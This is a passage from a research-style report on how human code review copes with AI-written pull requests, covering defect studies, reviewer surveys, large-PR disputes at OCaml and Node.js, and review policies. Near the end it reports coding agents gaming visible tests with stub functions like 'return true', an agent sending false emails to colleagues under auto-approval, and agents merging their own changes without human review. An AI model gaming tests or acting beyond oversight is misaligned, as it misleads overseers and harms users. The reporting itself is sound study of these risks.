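The Mazloomzadeh study uses a cruder method, counting a commit as a bug fix if its message contains a word such as "fix", "fail" or "broken". Such indirect signs can mislead. In Takerngsaksiri's data, only about a fifth of the agent-written pull requests with a possible fix had a confirmed one. Mislabelling, if random, tends to hide real differences. Agents in the Mazloomzadeh sample also often worked on documentation, where there is little to break. Takerngsaksiri's confirmed fixes are therefore better evidence, but the difference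 they show is modest, and the agents studied are now well over a year old.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from 19% to 84%.

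The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. If human reading had been catching many serious defects that the AI reviewers missed, faults after the merge should have become more common.

The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals as they would have without AI. Reversals therefore rose in number, even though they fell as a share of pull requests. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Reversals may also have become a poorer measure of quality, because a developer with an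 agent can often repair a faulty change instead of removing it. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and incidents.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI-written commits

A few researchers start with the worst outcomes, known vulnerabilities, and work backwards to their causes. A vulnerability discovered in public software usually gets an advisory and often a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue. Georgia Tech's SSLab uses its *Vibe Security Radar* to try to identify the CVEs caused by AI-written code. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody had tracked these CVEs before.

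Vibe Security Radar traces each fix back as SZZ does, then searches the commits it finds for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools. It then uses a language model to check whether the AI-written commit caused the vulnerability or only touched the same code.

By 24 March 2026, the project had scanned 46,831 advisories from May 2025 onwards and linked 78 CVEs to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. One of them let people who hadn't logged in make themselves administrators of a program called MyTube by registering a passkey.

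The count of 78 is a lower bound on the vulnerabilities AI caused, not a ratio, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. It equals 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of those had a fix to trace. Counting only that group raises the figure to about 0.7%, which still leaves out every AI-written commit without a signature. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. His team could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers had removed most traces of AI.

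The count rose from six CVEs in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Even if the quality of AI-written code stayed the same, the count would rise if there were more of it, if more people searched for vulnerabilities, or if more tools signed their commits. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how much AI-written code was in use and how long attackers and researchers had been able to examine it.

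Finding the commit that caused a vulnerability is difficult. An AI signature near an advisory may belong to the agent that fixed the flaw, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) studies such fixes. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes automatic tracing as unreliable. It uses an AI agent to search the commit history and keeps only the results that pass further validation.

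These counts also don't include any information about review. Some of the faulty commits may never have been reviewed, since a developer working alone can merge code without showing it to anyone. To count the vulnerabilities that escaped review, the Georgia Tech team would have to look up the pull request behind each commit and record who reviewed it, how large it was and how long the reviewer had.

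### Whether size or volume causes escapes

Even if a study found that large pull requests led to fixes far more often than small ones, that would not show that reviewers do worse on large changes. If all code had one defect per 100 lines and reviewers had a 60% chance of catching each defect, whatever the size of the change, a 100-line pull request would have a 40% chance of letting a defect through. A 1,000-line pull request would have ten defects, and the chance of at least one escaping would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99%. Reviewers would be equally good in both cases, and splitting the large change into ten would leave the same average number of escaped defects.

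Counting fixes per pull request will therefore tend to make size appear to hinder detection even when it has no effect. Dividing by lines changed removes this bias, and *Beyond Bug Fixes* did this when it compared agents. But the number of defects per line before review is still unknown, as it is in the Cisco data.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size in agent-written pull requests. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a confirmed fix. The odds were 2.4 times as high with ten times as many comments and other review activity, and 1.3 times as high with ten times as many lines reworked after the pull request opened. Comments presumably don't cause defects, so the most likely explanation is that difficult changes need more work before and after the merge. The estimates also hold the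 number of files constant, which deliberately removes part of the effect of size.

The effect of review volume is just as hard to isolate. At the company where reviewers' workload doubled, the AI models, the review tools and developers' habits all changed over the same months. A better comparison would follow the same reviewer through busy and quiet weeks and check whether similar changes needed a fix more often when they were reviewed in busy weeks. Workload was associated with missed bugs at Mozilla, which makes this worth testing, but that finding came from human-written code and relied on an error-prone method of tracing bugs.

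No published study appears to show that the size of an agent-written pull request, or the number of pull requests a reviewer had to handle, caused a defect to escape. Researchers could test the effect of size by adapting the method in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. For each vulnerability, that paper reconstructs the original change and makes a second version that repairs the flaw but keeps the unrelated edits. Researchers could place the same flaw in shorter and longer versions of a change and randomly assign them to reviewers. The repaired versions would show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Randomly varying the number of reviews each person has to finish would test the effect of workload in the same experiment.

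## Surveys and interviews with reviewers

Reviewers can describe whether they felt rushed and whether they read a change properly or skimmed it, which repositories and telemetry don't record. They don't know how many defects they missed, because they normally report the ones they notice. Their answers about workload and habits are therefore more reliable than their answers about how well review works.

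### Who took part

The most detailed evidence comes from Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 others. The study doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the company's ethics reviewers approved it.

The researchers chose interviewees with unusually heavy workloads. Seventeen came from two very large repositories, where the researchers started with the people who had commented on the most pull requests. Most of the others were recruited because they seemed to use AI when reviewing.

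In July and August 2026, the researchers emailed the survey to a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented on the company's code, and 9% gave usable answers.

The survey randomly assigned most respondents to questions about either the problems of code review or the use of AI for review, but gave everyone with no experience of AI review the questions about problems. Only respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted authoring compared the present with the past, and each saw only some of the comparisons. Most comparisons therefore rest on about 240 to 320 answers, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points even if the respondents were representative.

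### Volume, size and pressure

In the survey, 62% of respondents said they had found it difficult over the previous six weeks to keep up with the code they were expected or wanted to review, while 18% disagreed. More than half (56%) said keeping up had become harder since authors began using AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

The low response rate makes the 62% uncertain. The true share would be about 45% if people who were struggling were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, and about 77% if they were half as likely, perhaps because they had no time.

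| Reviewers' experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large or touched too many files | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| They spent extra time working out a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
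| The description lacked context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code looked right but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change when asked | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "too large", since the survey did not ask for line counts. The 60% could be consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, in which the average change grew by only about 6%, for several reasons. A reviewer who receives a third more pull requests will see a third more oversized ones even if their share stays the same. An average can also hide a growing number of enormous changes. Some companies may also have seen more growth than others. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, which measures developer productivity.

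The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, compared with an average of 3.2 hours at Google before coding agents. The comparison is loose because the survey covered only people who had reviewed code recently. According to Houck, earlier research found that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week.

Some interviewees said they felt rushed because they did not want to hold up colleagues. One said of pull request authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others said that managers assumed AI had made the whole job faster, without accounting for review time. Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week.

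### Fatigue and shallower reading

Of the respondents, 56% found review more mentally draining than before AI-assisted authoring (24% disagreed), and 53% had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee, whose organisation wanted him to stay in full control of the code, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests how heavy review loads lead to shallow reading. The researchers gathered blog posts and Reddit threads, used language models to label passages in a sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand what practitioners believe causes what. In these accounts, reviewers skim to get through a growing queue. Long spells of reviewing also make them less willing to review well, so they may read less closely even when they have time. More review time would help with the queue but could worsen the fatigue.

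These are practitioners' theories, which the researchers present as claims to test. People who post about code review tend to have strong opinions, some of them sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. The analysis can help find explanations but can't show how common each problem is.

A survey by the publisher LeadDev suggests that "manual review" is often less than a full reading. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Yet 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review and benefits if human review looks inadequate, so these percentages need support from other sources.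 Newman provides some support, finding that many reviewers read less thoroughly than they want to.

Most open-source reviewers, by contrast, described checking code more actively. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn, and asked what they had started or stopped doing since agent-written pull requests became common. Of 200 substantive answers, 125 described this kind of checking, such as running the code locally or inspecting its tests.

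Respondents may have preferred to mention habits they were proud of. But open-source maintainers can also leave a pull request unread, which employees often can't do. About half of Rahman's respondents (51%) were more likely to postpone or skip a very large agent-written change if its author had not divided it up clearly. An employee whose teammate is waiting for approval may find it easier to skim the change.

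### Faults that look correct

In Newman's survey, 40% of respondents said they now more often encountered code that looked right but was subtly wrong, and 26% said less often. This may understate the problem, because reviewers can only count faults that somebody eventually noticed. If they became worse at spotting such faults, they would report fewer of them, which would look like an improvement.

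One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but broke the way people view mail in about 99% of cases. The team realised this only after the merge.

Some practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* say the tidy appearance of AI-written code makes reviewers less careful. One wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others compensate by distrusting all AI-written code and reading every line, which takes longer. Neither the opinions nor the surveys show which reaction is more common.

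Reviewers also get little information about what they missed. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics. Without that information, a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to what they missed, as it was in Fregnan's experiment on file order.

Reviewers have long been able to check whether a puzzling line is a mistake by asking the author, but this works less well when the author hasn't read the code. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain a change when asked, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Others found they were coaching an agent through the human author, who passed it their comments and sent back its new code.

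An author's reputation has also become less useful to reviewers. Another interviewee used to read changes less closely when a colleague had a good record, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's work. Reviewers who can no longer rely on a colleague's record have to read more code closely, even if the number of changes stays the same.

### Where interviews and survey disagree

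Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept recurring, that authors did not properly address comments, and that some authors wasted reviewers' time. For each of these problems, more survey respondents reported improvement than worsening. Compared with before AI-assisted authoring, 24% said they saw repeated mistakes more often and 32% less often. The figures were 24% and 31% for inadequate responses to comments, and 22% and 31% for disrespect of the reviewer's time.

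Newman and colleagues suggest that interviewees' heavier workloads may explain part of the difference. If 5% of pull requests come from careless authors, a reviewer who handles ten pull requests a week sees one of these every two weeks, while a reviewer who handles 100 a week, as one interviewee did, sees five a week. Many interviewees also worked in a repository with a lot of old code, whose conventions AI tools often got wrong.

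The interviews and survey also differ on descriptions and tests. Interviewees said AI-written descriptions often left out why a change was necessary, and AI-written tests could be meaningless. In the survey, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Respondents were evenly split on evidence of testing, with 34% on each side.

Both accounts may be accurate. Some interviewees thought that AI had led more authors to include descriptions and tests. A description that lists every edit is better than a blank one, but the reviewer may still have to guess the purpose of the change. This would fit the finding that more reviewers now spend extra time working out poorly explained changes. In Rahman's survey, 65% of respondents selected a vague AI-generated description as a reason for postponing or skipping an agent-written pull request, making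 it the most common reason.

The survey gives a better estimate of how common these problems are. The interviews describe what happens to reviewers with the heaviest workloads, who are disproportionately important because they review a large share of the code.

### From lines to design and intent

Most of Newman's respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) also put more effort into checking that a change solved the right problem.

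Reviewers can shift their attention from individual lines to the design because AI tools handle routine faults, or because the volume of code leaves them no time to read it line by line. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and interviewees described both.

Reviewing only the design of a change can let defects escape. In Baum's experiment, a reviewer could approve the design of the column-moving feature without noticing the swapped positions. Reviewing at this higher level is safe only if tests or AI reviewers catch such errors, and neither does so reliably.

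Some design work has also moved into review. 44% of respondents said authors discussed their designs less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that an agent makes it quick to try an idea in code, so a team may not debate the design until the pull request is open. A fundamental objection at that point means discarding finished work.

Other benefits of review may be shrinking. Among respondents, 62% agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring (19% disagreed), and 50% agreed that review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches (28% disagreed). One interviewee no longer felt like a mentor to engineers and felt they were only passing messages to the engineers' language models.

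They were divided on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase (43% and 38%). This matters because *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes a possible vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave people knowing less about the code, which makes their later reviews worse. Even careful reviewers could fall into it if they look only at intent and results. "We are not reviewing the recipe," one practitioner wrote. "We are tasting the dish." People may be slow to notice what they no longer understand, so a survey may not detect the problem early.

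### AI reviewers and the workload puzzle

Among Newman's respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. On speed, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, and 11% said slower.

None of the study's four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

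One explanation is that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. An interviewee said he had written his own review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. The invented figures below show how AI could help everyone and still appear to do harm.

| Reviewers struggling to keep up | Heavy load | Light load | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 72 of 90 (80%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
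| Non-users | 9 of 10 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

AI users are less likely to struggle than non-users at either level of load, but more likely to struggle overall because most people with heavy loads use AI. Comparing people with similar loads would reveal the benefit, but Newman's tests did not adjust for load.

Reviewing extra code could also take up the time AI saves. If an AI tool shortened each review by 20% and the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, as in Chen and Stratton's data, total review time would still rise by about 9%. This would explain the association with difficulty if the teams that use AI most for review also use it most to write code.

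AI may save less time than people think. Most respondents who saw AI comments on a pull request (89%) checked whether the comments were valid, and 28% found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. In Tufano's experiment, a much older AI tool did not save reviewers time.

Newman's survey can't show which explanation is right, partly because one group rated AI's effect on speed and quality and another rated their own difficulty keeping up. The interviews better support the explanation that overload leads to AI use, but more than one explanation may be true.

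Many respondents encountered these problems with AI reviewers at least half the time: missed important issues (54%), comments that were too long or complex (53%), and comments that were not worth making (42%). Respondents could report a missed issue only if somebody else had spotted it. One interviewee had also seen authors introduce new problems by changing their code to satisfy a plausible but mistaken AI comment.

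Of the people asked, 79% used AI to understand a pull request, 46% chose which AI-generated comments to post, and 23% let the tool post its comments automatically. One interviewee avoided running AI on other people's changes because he would then feel responsible for checking all of its output.

After relying on an AI review, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they had not looked closely enough at the code. Newman and colleagues found strategies, such as giving the tool the team's own instructions, that developers considered helpful for the other main problems with AI review, but found none for overreliance.

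### Coping strategies

Respondents also marked the strategies they had used or seen for relieving reviewers, apart from using AI to review, and then picked the two most helpful. The last column shows how many picked each strategy, as a percentage of those who had used or seen it, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Picked as one of the two most helpful | Picked by those who had used or seen it |
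|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting | 41% | 27% | 65% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 70% |
| Teams document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 45% |
| Changes must be ready before review, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% | 35% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Blocking changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% | 60% |
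| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | 80% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 15% |

Self-review and stated intent score well on every measure. Size limits score low in the third column mainly because few people had encountered one. Among those who had, about 60% picked them, close to the share for self-review. Training also scores higher when the figures account for how rare it is. The last column overstates the popularity of rare strategies if the people who knew them had few others to choose from, so small differences between its figures mean little.

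The favourite strategy involving AI was also a form of self-review, in which authors run an AI review on their own changes before asking a person to review them. Most respondents (69%) had seen authors do this. In a statistical model of people's preferences, this strategy had a 29% chance of being ranked first out of 14, compared with 7% if all were equally popular.

Reviewers felt that the strategies helped, but no one checked whether they reduced escaped defects. Paulk's data provide some independent support for self-review, but the developers in that data had written the code themselves. An author who has never read an agent's code starts with much less understanding of it, and may accept an AI review of it as readily as they accepted the code.

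Explaining the intent of a change gives the reviewer something to check the code against, but it could also make the reviewer less critical, as the code authors' notes may have done in the Cisco study.

Reviewers also rationed their attention. Of those surveyed, 57% had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, 41% decided at the outset whether a change deserved a full review, 40% sorted their queue by importance, and 36% matched their effort to the risk. No strategy stood out as the most helpful.

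Rationing review effort makes sense if reviewers can tell where defects are likely to be. But in LeadDev's survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. A reviewer who skips a file that contains a defect will feel less burdened and may never learn about the defect.

Thirty-eight percent of reviewers had also become more selective in their comments, avoiding minor issues. This makes comment counts harder to interpret, because a team could leave fewer comments per thousand lines while noticing just as many problems.

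### Who bears the cost

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers when they think an agent-written pull request deserves their time. Of the respondents, 67% wanted passing tests before they would start, and 57% wanted a clear description. Only 8% said they tried to review every pull request fairly regardless of problems such as size, missing tests or a vague description.

Respondents objected less to AI itself than to authors who left the checking to someone else. One described code that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In 73 of 128 usable answers about unequal effort, reviewers said they were more willing to spend time on a change when the author had visibly done so. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output without much thought, 56% would ask for evidence that the person understood it, and 13% would close the pull request if the output looked unmodified.

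The researchers also asked how likely people would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. For code reorganisation meant to leave behaviour unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a human-written change and 20% an AI-written one. The gap was smaller for low-risk cleanup (86% and 74%). Few were likely to accept security-sensitive code in either case (8% and 5%).

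These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of authorship. Everyone answered about human-written changes first, which invited a comparison, and the AI version put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. When Butler's team randomly varied whether the author disclosed using AI, reviewers' ratings of the code hardly changed. The studies measured different things, since a reviewer can rate code highly and still want its author to explain it. But Butler's participants did not know they were comparing human and AI authorship, so their ratings are better evidence of how reviewers react to AI use in practice. Rahman's survey is more informative about the conditions reviewers want authors to meet.

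## Case reports: very large changes and the rules organisations adopted

A project that receives a very large agent-written change has to refuse it, ask for it in smaller pieces, or find someone willing to read it all. A few projects have made that choice publicly.

### 13,000 lines for OCaml

In November 2025, the developer Joel Reymont submitted about 13,000 lines of AI-written code to the compiler for the OCaml programming language. The change added debugging information in the standard DWARF format, which lets programmers use ordinary debugging tools on compiled programs. The maintainers rejected it. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, they cited copyright concerns, a shortage of reviewers and a poor fit with the project's practices.

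joshua stein (2025) quotes two remarks from the pull request's discussion. One is "I did not write a single line of code but carefully shepherded AI". The other, about a particular decision, is "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." Reviewers could not learn the reason for that decision from the author.

Reymont defended the work in a forum thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, explaining that he was not a compiler developer by trade and just needed the feature. When the code's originality came up, he had an AI system compare it with existing work. The output described substantial differences, but it was a second piece of AI output for the maintainers to check. He also quoted a comment that the difficulty had always been adding the feature with a maintenance burden the maintainers would accept, which working code alone does not demonstrate.

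Reymont made a similar offer to a Julia package in the same week. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a maintainer closed the roughly 20,000-line pull request and invited him to submit separate ones that each did one thing. Another participant said they would refuse a change that size to their own package because they lacked the time and mental capacity to review it, could not maintain the package afterwards, and would be lending their credibility to code they didn't know. Reymont replied that debugging information could not be added piecemeal.

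Neither refusal shows that the code was faulty, because nobody seems to have reviewed it in full. The maintainers judged that checking it would take more effort than the feature was worth to them.

### 19,000 lines for Node.js

The next dispute involved an author the Node.js project already trusted. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, on millions of servers. Matteo Collina, a member of its technical steering committee, opened *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026) in January. The feature lets a program treat data in memory as files on disk. One developer quoted in InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) expected it to cut a 40-minute test run to three minutes.

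Collina built the change with the coding agent Claude Code over Christmas. In *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), he said that it was almost 19,000 lines long and that he had checked every line. By late March, it added or deleted 11,202 lines of tests, 9,234 of code and 1,281 of documentation. Reading all of that at 400 lines an hour would take 54 hours, and the code alone would take 23.

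He said he had not split it because the feature had to intercept file operations at more than 164 places inside existing functions, and because reviewers could judge the design only by seeing it in use. To help them, he wrote a ten-part guide to the code and told readers who cared only about the interceptions which three parts to read.

On the first day, Joyee Cheung, a fellow contributor, wrote that the design seemed to have overlooked requirements the project had collected from users four years earlier. Two months later, another reviewer found a functional defect. An operating system gives each open file a number, and Collina's virtual files had numbers starting at 10,000. His guide stated that these could not collide with real ones. After reading that, the reviewer checked the code and pointed out that Linux readily issues numbers above 10,000, so a busy program could have mistaken a virtual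 file for a real one. Collina switched to the package manager Yarn's numbering scheme, which another contributor had recommended.

Tests ran about 92% of the changed lines, but this fault would have appeared only with thousands of files open at once. In this case, an author's note helped a reviewer find a defect. In the tests of AI reviewers, by contrast, a confident description led every model to approve a faulty condition.

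By then the debate was now about whether the project should accept such changes at all. Fedor Indutny, a long-time contributor, started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which gathered 167 signatures. He doubted that an author could certify the right to submit AI-written code, and that reviewers could adequately verify so much of it. Lawyers for the foundation that supports Node.js had no objection to authors certifying such code. As for review, Node Weekly (2026) described Node.js users on Reddit as largely in favour of AI but against pull requests of more than 10,000 lines.

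Collina split the change in May. The first commit of the smaller pull request, *vfs* (Collina, 2026), added 8,157 lines, about 5,800 of them code, and left out every connection to the existing file functions. It merged on 23 May, according to the changelog *Major crypto, streams, and new VFS work* (2026), and worked only for users who switched on an experimental setting. *VFS lands, Buffer pooling grows* (2026) records the riskier connection to the file functions six days later.

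The smaller pull request took 17 days to merge, while the original was still open after four months. Splitting probably helped, but reviewers had already spent those months learning the code, so the comparison overstates the benefit. The first piece was also still 20 times Smart Bear's absolute maximum of 400 lines. Splitting also left an error in that first commit, whose documentation still described the connection to the file functions that Collina had just removed.

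*Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)* (du Hamel, 2026) records that the feature reached users in June. It remains experimental, and the current documentation, Node.js' *Virtual File System*, warns that it is not a sandbox, so it can't safely contain untrusted code. Few people are likely to depend on it yet, so a lack of bug reports would reveal little about how many defects reviewers missed.

### A failed split at Google

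In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes an enormous pull request that she prepared with an agent in Google's Office of the CTO. The pull request included a rewritten dashboard. She gives no line count but says no single reviewer could grasp it.

Her team tried to divide the change into pieces. The first piece could not merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Colleagues kept editing the same files, so pieces that had been ready no longer fitted the current code. By the end of the week the shared code was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole.

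The team made three changes to its review process. Reviewers could approve code on condition that its tests passed, which avoided 12-hour waits between time zones. They stopped commenting on style and concentrated on architecture. Every pull request now includes an AI-generated guide to what changed, what might break and how risky it is. Boonstra reports no figures on defects before or after these changes. If the guide omits a risk, a reviewer who relies on it may not check for it.

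### How cases become public

Case reports can show that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how often. These cases are public because the projects work in the open or because somebody chose to write about them. If an employee approves a 19,000-line change without reading it and nothing breaks, nobody disputes the change or writes about it.

The people reporting these cases also have interests in them. Boonstra's article appears on a site that sells Google's AI products. Collina co-founded Platformatic, which released the virtual file system as a separate package while the pull request was open. His factual claims are easier to trust because anyone can read the pull request and see what reviewers found.

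Incidents are even harder to document. To show that review failed, a report has to show that an agent wrote the faulty code, that a person reviewed and approved it, and that this code caused the harm. Public reports that show all three seem to be rare, partly because companies seldom publish the review history behind an outage. Boonstra describes an agent that sent false emails to 50 colleagues, but it was running in a mode that approved its actions automatically, so this was not a case of a reviewer missing a defect. One of Newman's interviewees said the team had merged the AI-written fix that broke mail viewing, but the account is anonymous and nobody outside the company can check it.

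### Keeping a human review for every change

Organisations have responded with three broad policies. The most conservative keeps a person responsible for reading every change. By Collina's account, the Linux kernel requires anyone who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and sign for it personally, and forbids agents to sign. In its policy text, Node.js lets contributors use any tool but expects them to understand every change they propose. webpack, a JavaScript packaging tool project, calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it leaves maintainers to do the design and review work.

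These rules make the author the first reviewer. They don't give the second reviewer more time, so projects also limit incoming changes.

**Size caps** block a pull request above a set number of lines. A cap makes authors organise their work, but it doesn't reduce the amount of code. Under a 400-line cap, Collina's 19,000 lines would have become 48 pull requests.

**Dependent changes**, often called a stack, divide a feature into pull requests that merge in order. For example, the first might store discount codes, the next might calculate the discount, and the last might add the button that customers press. Each pull request is short, and people can review them in parallel, but one slow review delays merging every later change. If each of four changes independently has an 80% chance of approval within a day, the chance that the whole stack is ready by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Boonstra's team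 had this problem. The experiment on splitting found no gain in defect detection, although the change it split was small.

**Closing unsolicited pull requests** protects reviewers most directly. *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. OpenClaw, by contrast, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. A maintainer who reviewed ten a day would need more than 250 days to clear them, even if no more arrived. However, closing unsolicited pull requests gives newcomers fewer ways to earn trust.

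**Agreement in advance** lets maintainers refuse a large change before much work has gone into it. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) lists this among the ideas that Node.js contributors discussed in April, after the dispute. An author would write a short design document and find a willing maintainer before opening a large pull request. Cheung's point about the forgotten requirements could then have come up before anyone generated the code.

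**Senior sign-off** means that an experienced person must also approve AI-written code. One company in Chen and Stratton's interviews adopted this rule after outages. It assigns the riskiest work to the best-informed people, but they also have the longest review queues.

The best argument for this policy is about responsibility. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that if machines can't be accountable, the people who are must be able to understand what the machines produce. Review also helps a second person understand the code, which matters when it fails and its author is unavailable.

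The objection to this policy is that a rule can require reviewers to approve a change but can't make them understand it. If output keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't, they will keep approving changes but read them less carefully. The same essay predicts that machines will write and review changes overnight "for humans to rubber stamp in the morning". The policy therefore works only if an organisation is willing to produce less code than its agents could. The essay accepts this limit, but a company may find it difficult to do so if its competitors don't.

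### Spending human attention by risk

Another policy is to choose what people read closely, since they can't read everything that way. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that automated checks should direct human input to where it is most important, not necessarily eliminate it.

Organisations usually do this with risk tiers. The online shop from the beginning of this report might use the following rules, invented for illustration.

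| Tier | Example | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | New wording on a help page | Tests and an AI reviewer | Release to everyone |
| Medium | A new delivery charge | One person reads the logic and the tests | Release to 5% of customers first |
| High | Payments or staff permissions | Two people read every line, including the code's owner | Release to staff, then 1% of customers, then everyone |

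The approach in the last column replaces some review with staged release, in which a few users receive a change before the rest. Engineers compare error rates between the two groups and return to the old version (rollback) if the new one does worse. They can also put a change behind a setting that is off by default, as with the Node.js feature.

Staged release works well for faults that are frequent and visible. If a new checkout page fails for one customer in ten, a trial with 1,000 customers will produce about 100 failures. If it fails for one in 1,000, the same trial has a 37% chance of producing no failures, and a single failure would be easy to miss among ordinary errors. If the page were then released to 100,000 customers, about 100 would hit the fault.

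Some faults don't appear in error rates. A page that shows customers each other's addresses may load without errors, and a security flaw causes no trouble until somebody attacks it. Rollback restores the old code, but it can't recall the emails that Boonstra's agent sent or make leaked data private again. Switching a feature off may also give only partial protection. Collina warned that the riskiest parts of his change, where it touched existing functions, would run even with the feature off.

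Reviewers already ration their attention, and a written rule is better than leaving each tired reviewer to decide what to skim. Yu's experiment, in which reviewers who saw risk scores found more defects, also gives the policy some support.

Risk tiers require somebody to assess a change before anyone has read the code, and LeadDev's survey suggests that reviewers often can't. Line counts are a poor guide, since swapping two values in one line can break a feature. File locations are better, because a company knows where its payment code is, but a harmless-looking edit to a shared function can change how payments behave. Low-risk changes depend on tests and AI reviewers, which both miss defects. An organisation can check its tiers by having people fully review a random sample of low-risk changes, and if they find serious defects, the tiers are wrong.

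### Dropping human code reading

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, formed a three-person AI team in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules: people must not write code, and people must not review it.

StrongDM's AI team first relied on tests that the agents could see. The agents found shortcuts, such as a function containing only `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. So the engineers wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team to test the product aggressively.

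A language model then judges the results. The team measures satisfaction, the share of all observed runs that would probably have satisfied the user. Agents built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira to make thousands of runs an hour possible. The team can also use these imitations to rehearse failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

This testing may be more thorough than most human-written software receives, but it covers only the scenarios somebody thought to describe. The faulty `can_withdraw` function would pass every scenario except one where a customer withdraws their exact balance. A reviewer might notice the wrong comparison without having thought of that case in advance.

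Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that three OpenAI engineers, later seven, used the company's Codex agent to build an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months, through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review is optional. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they approve, and it often merges the result itself.

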